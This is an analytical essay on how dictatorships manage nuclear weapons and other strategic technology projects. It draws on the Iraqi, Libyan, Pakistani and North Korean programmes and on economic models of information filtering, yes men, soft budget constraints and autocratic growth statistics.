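Hymans blames bad management. A bomb project needs many highly educated people to cooperate and think for themselves. He argues that they do this when managers give them ample resources, leave them in control of their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. The kind of state affects whether they get such managers. In some states, officials follow fixed rules and hold their posts on merit, which makes it hard for a leader to interfere. In what Hymans calls neo-patrimonial states, the ruler treats the government as his own property, and any technical decision can become political.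 The ruler manages scientists by playing on their greed and fear, and they learn to blame each other and avoid attention.

This theory is mainly about motivation. Even if demoralised scientists reported every delay honestly, Hymans would still expect their project to go badly.

He rejects poverty as the main cause, because China succeeded during a famine while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. He also doubts that failed programmes simply lacked determined leaders, since France's programme did well with lukewarm political support.

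To test the theory, Hymans compared the projects' results with an index of government capacity, but he calls the index crude and relies mostly on detailed histories of four countries. Iraq is his main example of failure. He chose China because it looked like an exception, a neo-patrimonial state that had built a bomb. He argues that China's programme did well when Mao's colleagues could restrain him.

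The other two cases fit less well. Josip Broz Tito, Yugoslavia's ruler, ordered a bomb after India's nuclear test in 1974, but much of the country's scientific talent had already left for the West. In Argentina, President Juan Perón trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist, and in 1951 wrongly announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Kampani, writing in McAllister and colleagues, objects that neither case shows a ruler ruining good scientists' work by meddling. He thinks a leader's greater difficulty is judging experts whose work he can't understand, which fits Perón's mistake well.

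### Iraq's promise to Saddam

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osiraq, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Iraq's leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was then under house arrest because he had objected when the regime jailed a colleague. Saddam Hussein released him and put him in charge of a secret weapons project. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no such project before the attack, and that the attack pushed it towards a slower way of making bomb material.

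Jafar's team chose electromagnetic isotope separation. Engineers turn a uranium compound into vapour, give the atoms an electric charge and shoot them through a magnetic field, which bends their paths into half-circles. Uranium-238 is about 1.3 per cent heavier than uranium-235, so its half-circle is about 0.6 per cent wider (the radius is proportional to the square root of the mass). If the half-circle is two metres across, the two kinds of atom land about 13 millimetres apart, and engineers can catch them in separate pockets. But charged atoms repel one another, so a strong beam spreads until the two streams overlap. Each machine therefore has to use a weak beam and collects very little, so making enough for a bomb takes hundreds of machines.

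The Manhattan Project used the method, but the United States later replaced it with cheaper ones. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, Iraq chose it because it was largely unclassified, Iraqi industry could manage it, and the main equipment was not on other countries' export control lists.

Iraq's nuclear programme progressed slowly. In 1985, its leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, as Braut-Hegghammer recounts in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016). They did not say exactly what it would be, which may have protected them by making delays harder to prove.

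In April 1987 Jafar gave the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission his quarterly report. In a passage from her book that she discusses on The Page 99 Test, Braut-Hegghammer writes that he seemed nervous and went into far more detail than usual. The project could not meet the deadline. Its machines still gave no reliable results in pilot trials, and it had neglected other methods to pay for this one. Al-Kittal, one of the commissioners, asked whether they would report this to Saddam, and they decided not to. The discussion went on for hours, and participants later called it the most stressful meeting of the programme.

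This is a clear case of information filtering. The commissioners knew the project would miss its deadline, but Saddam did not. He would probably have acted if he had known, because he changed the project's management once the delays became impossible to deny.

Saddam already suspected that his scientists were telling him only part of the truth. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), also by Braut-Hegghammer, explains that he had no means of auditing them. He had divided the state into competing agencies, which made him safer but left nobody with both the expertise and the authority to inspect the work. The commissioners therefore had little reason to fear exposure by outsiders, whereas Beria had his own officers in every plant.

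### Hussein Kamil takes over

When the scientists could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency, headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the nuclear programme. Hibbs dates the takeover to May 1987.

Kamil turned the programme towards gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a fast rotor so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. It uses much less electricity than magnets do, but the rotor must be extremely well made. In 1987 Kamil asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years, but he said one because he was afraid of displeasing Kamil. Kamil gave him 45 days. According to Hymans, the team rushed, and the costly rotor cracked on its first test run.

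Obeidi's answer was also bad information, and he gave it only out of fear. But Kamil did not always carry out his threats. He said he would imprison anyone who deliberately delayed the work but, as Braut-Hegghammer notes, he never did, because he had too few people who could do the job.

Scholars disagree about whether Kamil ruined the programme or rescued it. Hymans thinks he wore out the scientists by making them compete, repeat each other's work and change methods halfway. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the programme was beginning to progress under him, partly because he ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. A German firm, H+H, assisted the centrifuge team from about 1988. According to an estimate on exportcontrols.info, if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it would have had plants by the mid-1990s that could supply several bombs a year.

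Hymans puts more weight on what Iraq had made. After ten years and $1 billion, it had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Equipment and foreign advice might have changed that, so the forecast of a bomb in the mid-1990s is not absurd. Even if that forecast was right, Iraq would have taken about 14 years, twice the average for the early projects.

Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Two weeks later Kamil ordered a crash programme to make a bomb from enriched uranium fuel that Iraq had bought legally for its research reactors. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, says this could have yielded one or two weapons, in 1991 at the earliest. That autumn Kamil falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of acquiring nuclear weapons. The claim came too late to have caused the invasion, but it shows that Saddam still wasn't getting accurate reports after putting a relative in charge.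 Kamil was loyal enough to be trusted with the project, but he now had the same reasons as Jafar's colleagues to hide its failures.

### Libya's unopened crates

Muammar Qaddafi tried to get nuclear weapons for about three decades and never came close. In the 1970s he dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in what he called a cultural revolution. Libya had too few scientists and engineers, so it hired foreigners, many of them Egyptian. During a short war with Egypt in 1977, some of the Egyptians went on strike and apparently won better conditions.

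Libya's money could not make up for this. Braut-Hegghammer describes a programme in which telephones and photocopiers did not work and nobody could repair broken laboratory equipment. Technicians left some machines in their boxes because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would damage them. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet-built research reactor because the Libyans could not filter its cooling water. Some staff stayed away because of the commute or second jobs. Scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without result.

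Libya then tried to buy everything it needed from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology on the black market. Hymans quotes a 2005 US government report that found Libya had bought everything Khan offered but could not "put them together and make them work". After Qaddafi gave up the project in 2003 as part of a settlement with the United States and Britain, international inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

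Libya's leaders were misinformed too. VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, reports that they believed they were only five years from a bomb. But honest reports would not have helped Qaddafi much, because he lacked the people to act on them. In Iraq, by contrast, better information in 1985 might have led Saddam to drop a poor method several years sooner.

### Too much interference or too little oversight?

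Braut-Hegghammer and Hymans agree that weak institutions ruined the Iraqi and Libyan programmes. Hymans blames rulers for interfering too much, but Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam and Qaddafi mostly left their scientists alone, and that both projects drifted because nobody competent was checking on them.

Her account fits the years before 1987 better. Kampani points out that Saddam took a hands-off approach from 1981 to 1987, yet the scientists made little progress. He blames poor management by Jafar, who kept his teams from sharing information and insisted on an unusual device for charging the uranium atoms when a proven design existed.

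Kampani also asks why the same regime succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. The missile programme is an especially difficult case for Hymans because Kamil ran it too. According to the Washington Institute, Iraqi engineers began studying how to extend the range of their Soviet Scud missiles in late 1986, had validated the new design by August 1987 and were producing the al-Husayn missile by April 1988. Their task was much easier, however, because they started with a missile that worked and within months could fire a modified one to see how far it flew. Engineers in a uranium programme have to build a new industry before they have anything comparable to test. Kamil's methods may have done less harm where engineers could find and correct mistakes quickly.

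The Soviet Union is another problem for the theory. Matthew Fuhrmann, also in McAllister and colleagues, classes Stalin's state as neo-patrimonial but calls its bomb project the second most efficient in history. He adds that the United States, whose project was the most efficient, scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on Hymans's index. Fuhrmann thinks the United States moved fast partly out of urgency, because it was fighting the largest war in history.

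Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies that exceptional people or circumstances can overcome. He regards the Soviet bureaucracy as a variation on the western European state, bad at many things but good at large scientific projects. He gives Nie Rongzhen much of the credit for China's bomb. These are reasonable readings of the history, but they make the theory harder to refute. If a badly governed state builds a bomb, one can usually find a well-run office inside it and credit that office. The theory would be more convincing if someone had measured the quality of these offices before knowing which projects succeeded.

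### Treaties and export controls

The main rival explanation for the slowdown is outside pressure. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, when the slowdown began, and most countries eventually joined it, promising not to build nuclear weapons. Hymans answers that the treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, when governments expanded their export control lists and inspectors began to search more like detectives.

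Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, also doubts that controls on technology explain much. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. After that, a country mainly needed to know how to run a research and development programme. The exceptions were Libya and possibly Iraq, which were held back by their own institutions.

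Even weak export controls seem to have delayed Iraq, though. Its engineers chose magnets in 1981 partly because they could buy the parts without alerting anyone, and they then devoted most of their effort to the magnets for six years. Better managers might have noticed the mistake sooner, but the engineers might not have chosen magnets if centrifuge parts had been freely on sale.

The treaty and American alliances also changed which countries tried to get the bomb. Kemp notes that Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built weapons. If well-run states with powerful allies mostly stay out, the average project will get worse even if no kind of state has become worse at building bombs. Hymans would then be right about why Libya failed, but the treaty would still explain much of the slowdown.

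Some of the six failures also had little to do with management. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s under American pressure. Israel destroyed Syria's unfinished reactor in 2007. Fuhrmann suggests that Brazil lost interest as its region became safer. Only Iraq, Libya and Yugoslavia remain as plausible cases of mismanagement, and a war ended Iraq's programme before anyone could see whether it would succeed.

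### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan built a bomb despite weak civil institutions. The programme began in 1972 under a civilian government and continued after General Zia ul-Haq seized power in 1977. By most accounts, Pakistan could assemble a weapon by about 1987, and it tested several in May 1998. It therefore took about 15 years to develop a usable weapon and 26 to test one.

Pakistan had two advantages that Libya lacked. Khan had worked for a Dutch firm in the centrifuge industry and brought home designs and the names of suppliers. The army, the strongest institution in the country, protected the project through several changes of government. Kampani argues that a badly governed state can succeed if it has some well-organised scientific and industrial bodies to draw on, as Pakistan did. Khan later sold Libya much the same technology, so much of the difference in results came from the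 organisations that received it.

North Korea is a harder case for both theories because the Kim family has held as much personal power as any modern rulers. The country began work around 1980 and tested its first device in October 2006. Hymans took the explosion's small size as proof that North Korea had no working weapon, although American intelligence agencies had believed since the 1990s that it had one or two. He called its nuclear capability "measly" in an interview with The Diplomat (2012).

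North Korea's later tests weaken that judgement. In September 2017 it tested a device that most foreign experts estimated at more than 100 kilotons, several times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, and it tested long-range missiles the same year. Some of the earlier delay was also due to an agreement with the United States, not mismanagement. Under that agreement, North Korea stopped producing plutonium from 1994 to 2002. Excluding those eight years, it took about 18 years to reach its first test.

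The Kims wanted the bomb more consistently than Saddam or Qaddafi did. Good Authority reports that neither Saddam nor Qaddafi made it his main priority for long, because wars and threats to their rule kept distracting them. The Kims kept paying for it during a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. They also ordered six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Unlike Saddam, they could check their scientists' claims against estimates of each explosion's size published by foreign seismologists, who had no reason to flatter them.

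### Who seeks the bomb, and who gets it

Personalist rulers seem to want nuclear weapons more than other leaders do. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) measured personal rule from 1946 to 1999 with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces, and used a similar dataset for later years. In the years before they had the bomb, personalist regimes were pursuing one 5.4 or 7 per cent of the time, depending on which of two lists of nuclear programmes Way and Weeks used. For all other regimes the figure was 2.7 or 2.1 per cent.

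This gap could arise simply because personalist regimes are slow. Libya alone contributes more than 30 years of trying. To remove the effect of long failures, Way and Weeks also estimated how likely each kind of regime was to start a programme in a given year. In their simplest model, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely to start. The estimate is imprecise because the lists contain only 15 or 17 starts, but personalist regimes were more likely to start in every version they tried.

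They suggest that a personalist ruler wants the bomb partly because it protects him without strengthening his generals. A capable army can deter foreign enemies but can also stage a coup, whereas nuclear scientists are unlikely to overthrow him. He also has fewer colleagues who can refuse him the money. The claim that authoritarian states are faster holds in this respect, because such a ruler can launch a programme more easily than other leaders can.

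The evidence that personalist rulers get the bomb less often is weaker. If we count Stalin, Mao, the Kims, Saddam, Qaddafi and the Assads in Syria as personalist rulers, three of their six projects succeeded, compared with seven of the other ten. If we also count Tito's Yugoslavia, the figures are three of seven and seven of nine. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. The histories of Iraq and Libya are better evidence because they show how personal rule caused particular failures.

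Personal rule alone does not predict how a nuclear programme will turn out. Way and Weeks call Stalin's Soviet Union personalist but not neo-patrimonial, because one man dominated a large bureaucracy that still worked. Saddam and Qaddafi had deliberately weakened their bureaucracies to protect themselves. Low state capacity seems to have damaged their programmes, meaning that their governments could not reliably plan, staff, carry out and review a complicated project.

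This is only weak evidence against authoritarian states whose leaders share power with a party or an officer corps, because few of them have tried to build a bomb since 1970. Brazil's generals started a programme, and a later elected government ended it. Pakistan under Zia came closest to success, although a civilian government had started the project and it used stolen centrifuge designs.

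## From 1945 to 2026: models and statistics

Iraq's atomic energy commissioners hid a missed deadline because they feared Saddam, but rulers can be badly informed for reasons other than fear. Since 1945, economists have used simple models to explain several of these reasons. Others have compared growth and patents across many countries to see whether dictatorships do worse on average.

### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

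Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much of what a planning board would need to know to run an economy never gets into statistics. He was replying to the many economists in the 1940s who believed that a board with good statistics could do at least as well as markets. Statistics leave out, for example, what a foreman knows about an idle machine, or a shipper about a steamer that will sail half empty. Compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The board would therefore lack information it needs even if every official were honest.

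Prices solve part of this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of buyers use less of it, even though hardly any of them know the mine has closed.

Hayek made two concessions that matter for strategic technology. He admitted that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. He also thought planning would be much easier if planners could make detailed long-term plans and stick to them. Stalin's bomb project nearly met both conditions, because it relied mostly on physics and engineering and its goal never changed. Farming met neither condition. How densely to sow a particular field is the kind of thing Hayek thought only the person on the spot would know, so by his argument Mao's communes would have had trouble even without false harvest reports.

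Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, added self-interest to the explanation in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). Econlib summarises his argument that errors multiply as a message passes through more people, the same compounding that loses two-thirds of the bad news over five levels. A company can judge an employee partly by what he adds to its profits, but a ministry has no such measure, so its officials win promotion by pleasing their superiors. Mises Wire applies this to an American president, whose envoys have little reason to report that his policy is failing.

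Tullock suggested that superiors inspect work at random and without warning. This raises the chance of detection for everyone, even though the superior can make only a few inspections. He also thought that some tasks need more coordination than any organisation large enough to perform them could achieve, and that governments should not attempt them.

### Yes men

Employees may flatter a boss even when she would never punish them for bad news. Suppose a manager asks an engineer when a rocket will be ready, and her own rough estimate is 12 months. She will not learn the true answer for a long time, so she judges him by how close he comes to her estimate. If he has no idea what she thinks, he does best to work the problem out properly, because two people who both look carefully should reach similar answers. But if he has heard that she expects 12 months, he will name a figure near 12 even if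 his calculations point to 20. She then mistakes his answer for independent confirmation of her estimate.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how this incentive arises when a firm bases an employee's pay on his supervisor's opinion. The firm does this to make him work hard, but it also gives him a reason to agree with her. The firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep him honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Their solution would be hard to use in a dictatorship, because it relies on a contract the employee can enforce in court, and Saddam's scientists could not have enforced one against him.

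The problem disappears once the manager can judge the engineer's answer against a fact, such as whether a rocket flew or exploded, instead of against her own opinion. Yes men should therefore do the most harm in the long period before a project has anything to test, as in Iraq's uranium programme.

### The dictator's dilemma

Ronald Wintrobe's *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998) turned from what rulers know about projects to what they know about their own popularity. He argued that a dictator who silences his subjects has more reason to feel insecure. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with Nicolae Ceaușescu, the ruler of Romania. In December 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting cheers from a crowd his party had assembled, but the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

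They accept that repression hides discontent, but doubt that it always makes a ruler less secure, because a repressive state can also put down a revolt more easily. Their model weighs these two effects. Suppose a ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular, and neither he nor the opposition knows whether he is. They both see a crowd cheer. If he is popular, the crowd always cheers, and if he is unpopular, it cheers only out of fear. He can then mobilise the police, which takes resources but guarantees his survival. If he does not, the opposition can challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular. It considers a challenge worthwhile only if the chance that he is unpopular is above 30 per cent. The table shows the results for three invented regimes.

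| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a crowd cheers an unpopular ruler | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Cost of mobilising, if power is worth 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a ruler who hears cheers is popular | 77% | 57% | 43% |
| Would the opposition challenge a cheered ruler who did not mobilise? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the ruler does after hearing cheers | Relaxes | Takes the risk | Mobilises |
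| Average value of the ruler's position | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The mild ruler has no dilemma, because the opposition believes the cheers too. The moderate ruler is in Ceaușescu's position. He decides that the cheers are probably sincere, and 43 per cent of the time he is wrong and falls. The severe ruler knows least about his people but does best of the three, because he can act as if everyone hated him.

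Rigging elections helps the moderate ruler. If he always wins when he is popular, and arranges to win 57 per cent of the time when he is not, a victory is just convincing enough to keep the opposition at home. His chance of surviving after hearing cheers then rises from 57 to 82 per cent. Gehlbach and colleagues find that a ruler who can rig elections may choose more or less repression, depending on how easily he can build a repressive state.

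All of this is about revolts, not technology, but it suggests why a ruler might tolerate being badly informed about his projects. Frightened people hide both their opinions and their failed tests, and if the ruler can easily mobilise the police, he can survive without knowing about either. He loses a weapon or a power station because his engineers stay silent, but he may accept that loss to stay in office.

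### Loyal ministers and able ones

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked why dictators often surround themselves with mediocrities. They answered that an able minister is better at judging when a plot against the ruler would succeed. Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of the loyalty-competence trade-off in autocracies.

Suppose a ruler is weak 20 per cent of the time, and a coup succeeds only then. Plotters offer his minister a reward worth 3 if the coup succeeds, and the minister will suffer a punishment worth 1 if it fails. A dim minister cannot tell when the ruler is weak. He expects 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 from joining, so he stays loyal. An able minister recognises when the ruler is weak and betrays him only then. The ruler therefore always keeps office with a dim minister, but loses it 20 per cent of the time with an able one.

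An able minister may still be worth having. Suppose office is worth 10 to the ruler with the dim minister and 14 with the able one, and a fallen ruler retires quietly, which is worth 0 to him. If he has a 0.8 chance of staying in power with the able minister, he can expect 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 and should appoint the able one.

Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, model a ruler who represses his opponents. Repression makes him safer, but it also gives him more to lose, because the people he has persecuted will not let him retire. In the example, suppose that repression cuts the chance of weakness to 15 per cent but that falling from power now means death, which he counts as −20. The able minister is now worth 0.85 × 14 − 0.15 × 20 = 8.9, so the ruler does better with the dim one. The dim minister's bad advice makes a disastrous decision more likely. In their model, repression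 and bad decisions reinforce each other, so a ruler can act rationally throughout and still end up ill informed.

This trade-off should matter more when a ruler chooses someone to oversee a weapons laboratory than when he chooses its physicists, because even able physicists are in no position to stage a coup. Saddam gave the oversight job to his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, who misled him about the bomb and, despite the family tie, defected to Jordan in 1995.

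### The invasion of Ukraine

On 24 February 2022 Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, ordered a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a report by Zabrodskyi and colleagues for the British defence institute RUSI, describes a Russian plan to overrun the country in ten days and be ready to annex it by August. Within six weeks the Russian army had retreated from Kyiv. The war had killed hundreds of thousands of people by mid-2024, according to Sonin's *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War* (2024).

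Russia's invasion of Ukraine looks like an information failure, and there is good evidence that people below Putin knew better. The Washington Post's *Russia's spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed* (2022) reports that the FSB, Russia's security service, had commissioned prewar polls showing that much of Ukraine's population was ready to resist, yet encouraged the Kremlin to expect a quick Ukrainian collapse. Three weeks before the invasion, a retired colonel, Mikhail Khodaryonok, publicly warned in a Moscow newspaper that Ukrainians would fight and that Russia would not win quickly.

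Putin's own beliefs are harder to establish. The White House said in March 2022 that his advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going, but it was not a neutral source and was describing the weeks after he decided to invade. Putin had also made it very awkward for officials to predict fierce resistance. He had argued in a July 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, so anyone making that prediction would have been contradicting him, much as Peng Dehuai had contradicted Mao at Lushan.

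We don't know whether better reports would have stopped Putin from invading Ukraine. If he wanted Ukraine badly enough, he might have responded to an honest forecast by sending a larger army. Sonin thinks that no single model can explain the war, and that it would not have happened without Russia's imperial tradition.

Fear cannot explain the whole mistake, because American officials made part of it too. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. American intelligence agencies correctly predicted the invasion but overestimated the Russian army and underestimated the Ukrainian one.

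Egorov and Sonin list the invasion with Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Japan's attack on the United States and Mao's Great Leap. The list is persuasive about how such decisions happen, but it contains only disasters, so we can't use it to estimate how often personal rule leads to one. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 on false beliefs about its weapons, even though both had a free press and opposition parties to question those beliefs.

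### Two ways to approve a project

A government also has to decide which projects to start. Even able and honest reviewers make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends on how the government combines their judgements. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares a hierarchy, in which a proposal needs approval from a lower office and then a higher one, with a polyarchy, in which either of two independent firms can go ahead alone.

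Suppose each reviewer independently approves a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If both must agree, 49 per cent of good projects pass (0.7 × 0.7) and 4 per cent of bad ones (0.2 × 0.2). If one approval is enough, a good project is turned down only when both reviewers reject it, so 91 per cent pass (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), along with 36 per cent of bad ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The table applies both rules to 10 good proposals worth 20 each and 90 bad ones.

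| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net gain if a bad one costs 1 | Net gain if a bad one costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 4.9 | 3.6 | 94.4 | 80 |
| One approval is enough | 9.1 | 32.4 | 149.6 | 20 |

The looser rule is better as long as a bad project costs less than about 2.9, so it suits software, where a team can try an idea for a few months and drop it. The stricter rule is better for reactors and giant rockets, where a bad design costs billions or kills people. A dictatorship that requires every proposal to pass through a hierarchy should therefore lose more in technologies like software than in those like reactors and rockets.

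These figures hold only if the reviewers err independently. If the second reviewer approves whatever the first has approved, requiring two signatures gives the same result as requiring one, and 20 per cent of bad projects pass instead of 4. Frightened officials and yes men tend to agree in this way, so a hierarchy run by them is slow and still lets in bad projects.

### Why one funder can't stop

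Approving a bad project does less damage if the government can stop it early, but finishing it can be the sensible choice once money has been spent. Suppose a project costs 1 to start and then turns out to need another 1 before it can return 1.5. A funder who knew this at the beginning would not start, because the project loses 0.5 overall. But after the first 1 is spent, the funder can either spend 1 more to get 1.5 or stop and get nothing. Finishing cuts the total loss from 1 to 0.5.

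The project's manager can foresee this. He may gain reputation or perks from finishing a project even if it makes a loss, so he will apply for money even when he knows the project is bad. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Threatening to cut off bad projects does not help, because everyone knows the funder will not follow through.

In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) explain how dividing the money among several funders can make the threat believable. Suppose the finished project returns either 3 or nothing. Careful supervision costs the first funder 0.3 and gives the project a 50 per cent chance of success, for an expected return of 1.5. With lax supervision, the chance is 30 per cent and the expected return 0.9. A state bank that holds all the money will supervise carefully, because this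 raises the expected return by 0.6. It still gains 0.2 by finishing the project.

If the first bank has only 1 to lend, the manager needs a second bank to provide the rest. The second bank can't see how well the first has supervised him. Even if it assumed careful supervision, it would want 2 of the 3 that a successful project returns to cover its risk, leaving the first bank with 1. Careful supervision would then earn the first bank only an extra 0.2 and still cost it 0.3, so it would not bother. The second bank can work this out, so it refuses to lend 1 for a 30 per cent chance of getting at most 3 back. Managers of bad projects know that they will run out of money halfway, so they do not apply.

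*Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) describes another way in which several funders can commit themselves not to rescue a failing project. If each knows something the others don't about how to rescue it, and each has an interest in a different plan, they may find it so hard to agree that they let the project die. Funders may also turn down a rescue because they have better uses for the money, so the problem of rescuing failing projects is milder where good new projects are plentiful.

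The number of independent funders matters here, and it is not the same as the type of regime. Maskin and Xu report an argument that China hardened its budgets by giving local governments control of their own money, since none of them could afford to rescue many loss-making firms. In the United States, by contrast, Congress was the only possible funder of a Moon landing. Democratic governments also rescue failures, as the US government did with savings banks in the 1980s.

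Dewatripont and Maskin point out that separate funders, who keep budgets hard, will also turn away good projects that take a long time to pay off, because from outside these look like bad projects that have overrun. This is some of the best theoretical support for the claim that authoritarian states develop strategic technologies faster. A single funder that always keeps paying wastes money on hopeless projects, but it may also finish a 15-year project that private investors would have abandoned after five.

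### Screening too hard at the start

A planner who cannot stop bad projects has to avoid starting them. In the example of the two reviewers, a funder who can stop a bad project early might lose 1 on it, while one who has to finish it might lose 5. The strict rule is therefore the planner's best choice, but it rejects 5.1 of the 10 good proposals instead of 0.9. *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) argues that centralised economies relied on committees and expert reviews for this reason, and that both rejected promising projects and delayed the rest.

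*Innovation and Financial Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1992) argues that the same problem discourages a planner from trying several approaches at once. If each of five rival designs has a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67 per cent. A funder who can drop failing designs pays 1 unit for each failure, while a funder who has to finish them pays 2. The second funder therefore starts fewer designs and is more likely to end up with none that works.

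Early screening does more harm when reviewers know less at the start. Maskin and Xu argue that reviewers could judge aerospace proposals fairly well because the physics was already understood, but had little knowledge to help them judge proposals for the first computers. The theory therefore explains why centralised economies did badly in computers but not in nuclear or aerospace technology.

The soft budget constraint only partly explains the Soviet record. The N1 Moon rocket suffered more from too little testing than from poor screening, and Soviet leaders eventually cancelled it. In computing, the quarrel over Glushkov's network and the decision to copy IBM had little to do with a fear of being unable to stop projects once they had begun. The soft budget constraint is probably one of several reasons the Soviet Union did better in rockets than in computers.

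### Growth figures and night lights

Comparisons of growth across countries have to rely on official statistics, and dictatorships compile their own. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared reported GDP with the night-time light recorded by satellites in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. Places usually get brighter as they get richer. Suppose 10 per cent more light goes with 3 per cent more reported output in democracies and 4 per cent more in dictatorships. Unless dictatorships use light differently, the extra percentage point is probably exaggeration.

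Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent. At that rate, a country that grew by 4 per cent a year would report 5.4 per cent, and after 20 years its official GDP would be 31 per cent too large. Farming, oil and urbanisation did not explain the overstatement in his tests. It was larger for the parts of GDP that depend most on government figures, such as public spending, and it appeared after countries had become too rich for some foreign aid and so no longer gained by looking poor.

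These results show that autocracies publish inflated figures, but not who is being deceived. Local officials may have deceived the ruler, as they did in China in 1958, or the ruler may know the true figures and be deceiving everyone else. The satellites would record the same lights in both cases. A priority programme can have honest internal reports even in a country whose published statistics are false.

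In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues estimated how a change of regime affects a country's income, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after a recession and would have recovered anyway, so they compared these countries with others whose output had recently followed a similar path. As a second test, they used the waves in which democracy spreads through neighbouring countries, since a wave that starts abroad is less likely to reflect a country's own economic prospects. They found that democracy raised income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. If dictators exaggerate growth, the true effect may be larger.

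Twenty per cent over 25 years is about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. That makes a large difference to living standards, but a dictator can easily make up for it in one favoured field. If a rival has a 20 per cent larger economy and spends 1 per cent of its income on a weapon, the poorer state could match it by spending 1.2 per cent. Democracy's average effect on growth is therefore a very poor guide to who will finish a particular project first. It matters more in a contest that lasts for decades, because the richer country can afford more projects.

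### A wider spread

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, offer one explanation for the wider spread of growth rates among autocracies. In a centralised system, a few people choose the managers, so the whole system benefits if they are capable of choosing well and suffers if they are not. When many people choose managers, good and bad choices tend to cancel out.

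Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether individual rulers affect economic growth by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Such deaths come at more or less random times, so a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. Growth shifted after autocrats died, but they found no clear shift after democratic leaders died. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, caution that growth in autocracies varies a lot for other reasons, so growth under one ruler is a poor guide to what he contributed.

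Exaggeration could also account for some of the spread. If every autocracy multiplied its true growth rate by 1.35, the standard deviation of the reported rates would be 35 per cent too high. But Martínez found more exaggeration in years of low growth, which would make the reported figures smoother than the real ones.

National economic growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. But growth also depends on wars, harvests and oil prices, so this does not show that autocracies' technology projects vary as much.

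### Patents and inventions

Patents are a more direct measure of technology. Rich democracies produce far more of them per person than most dictatorships, but their wealth and better universities could also contribute to this. Gao, Zang and colleagues tried to separate these influences in *Does Democracy Cause Innovation?* (2017) by comparing countries before and after they became democratic with countries whose political systems had not changed. In data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010, they found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality.

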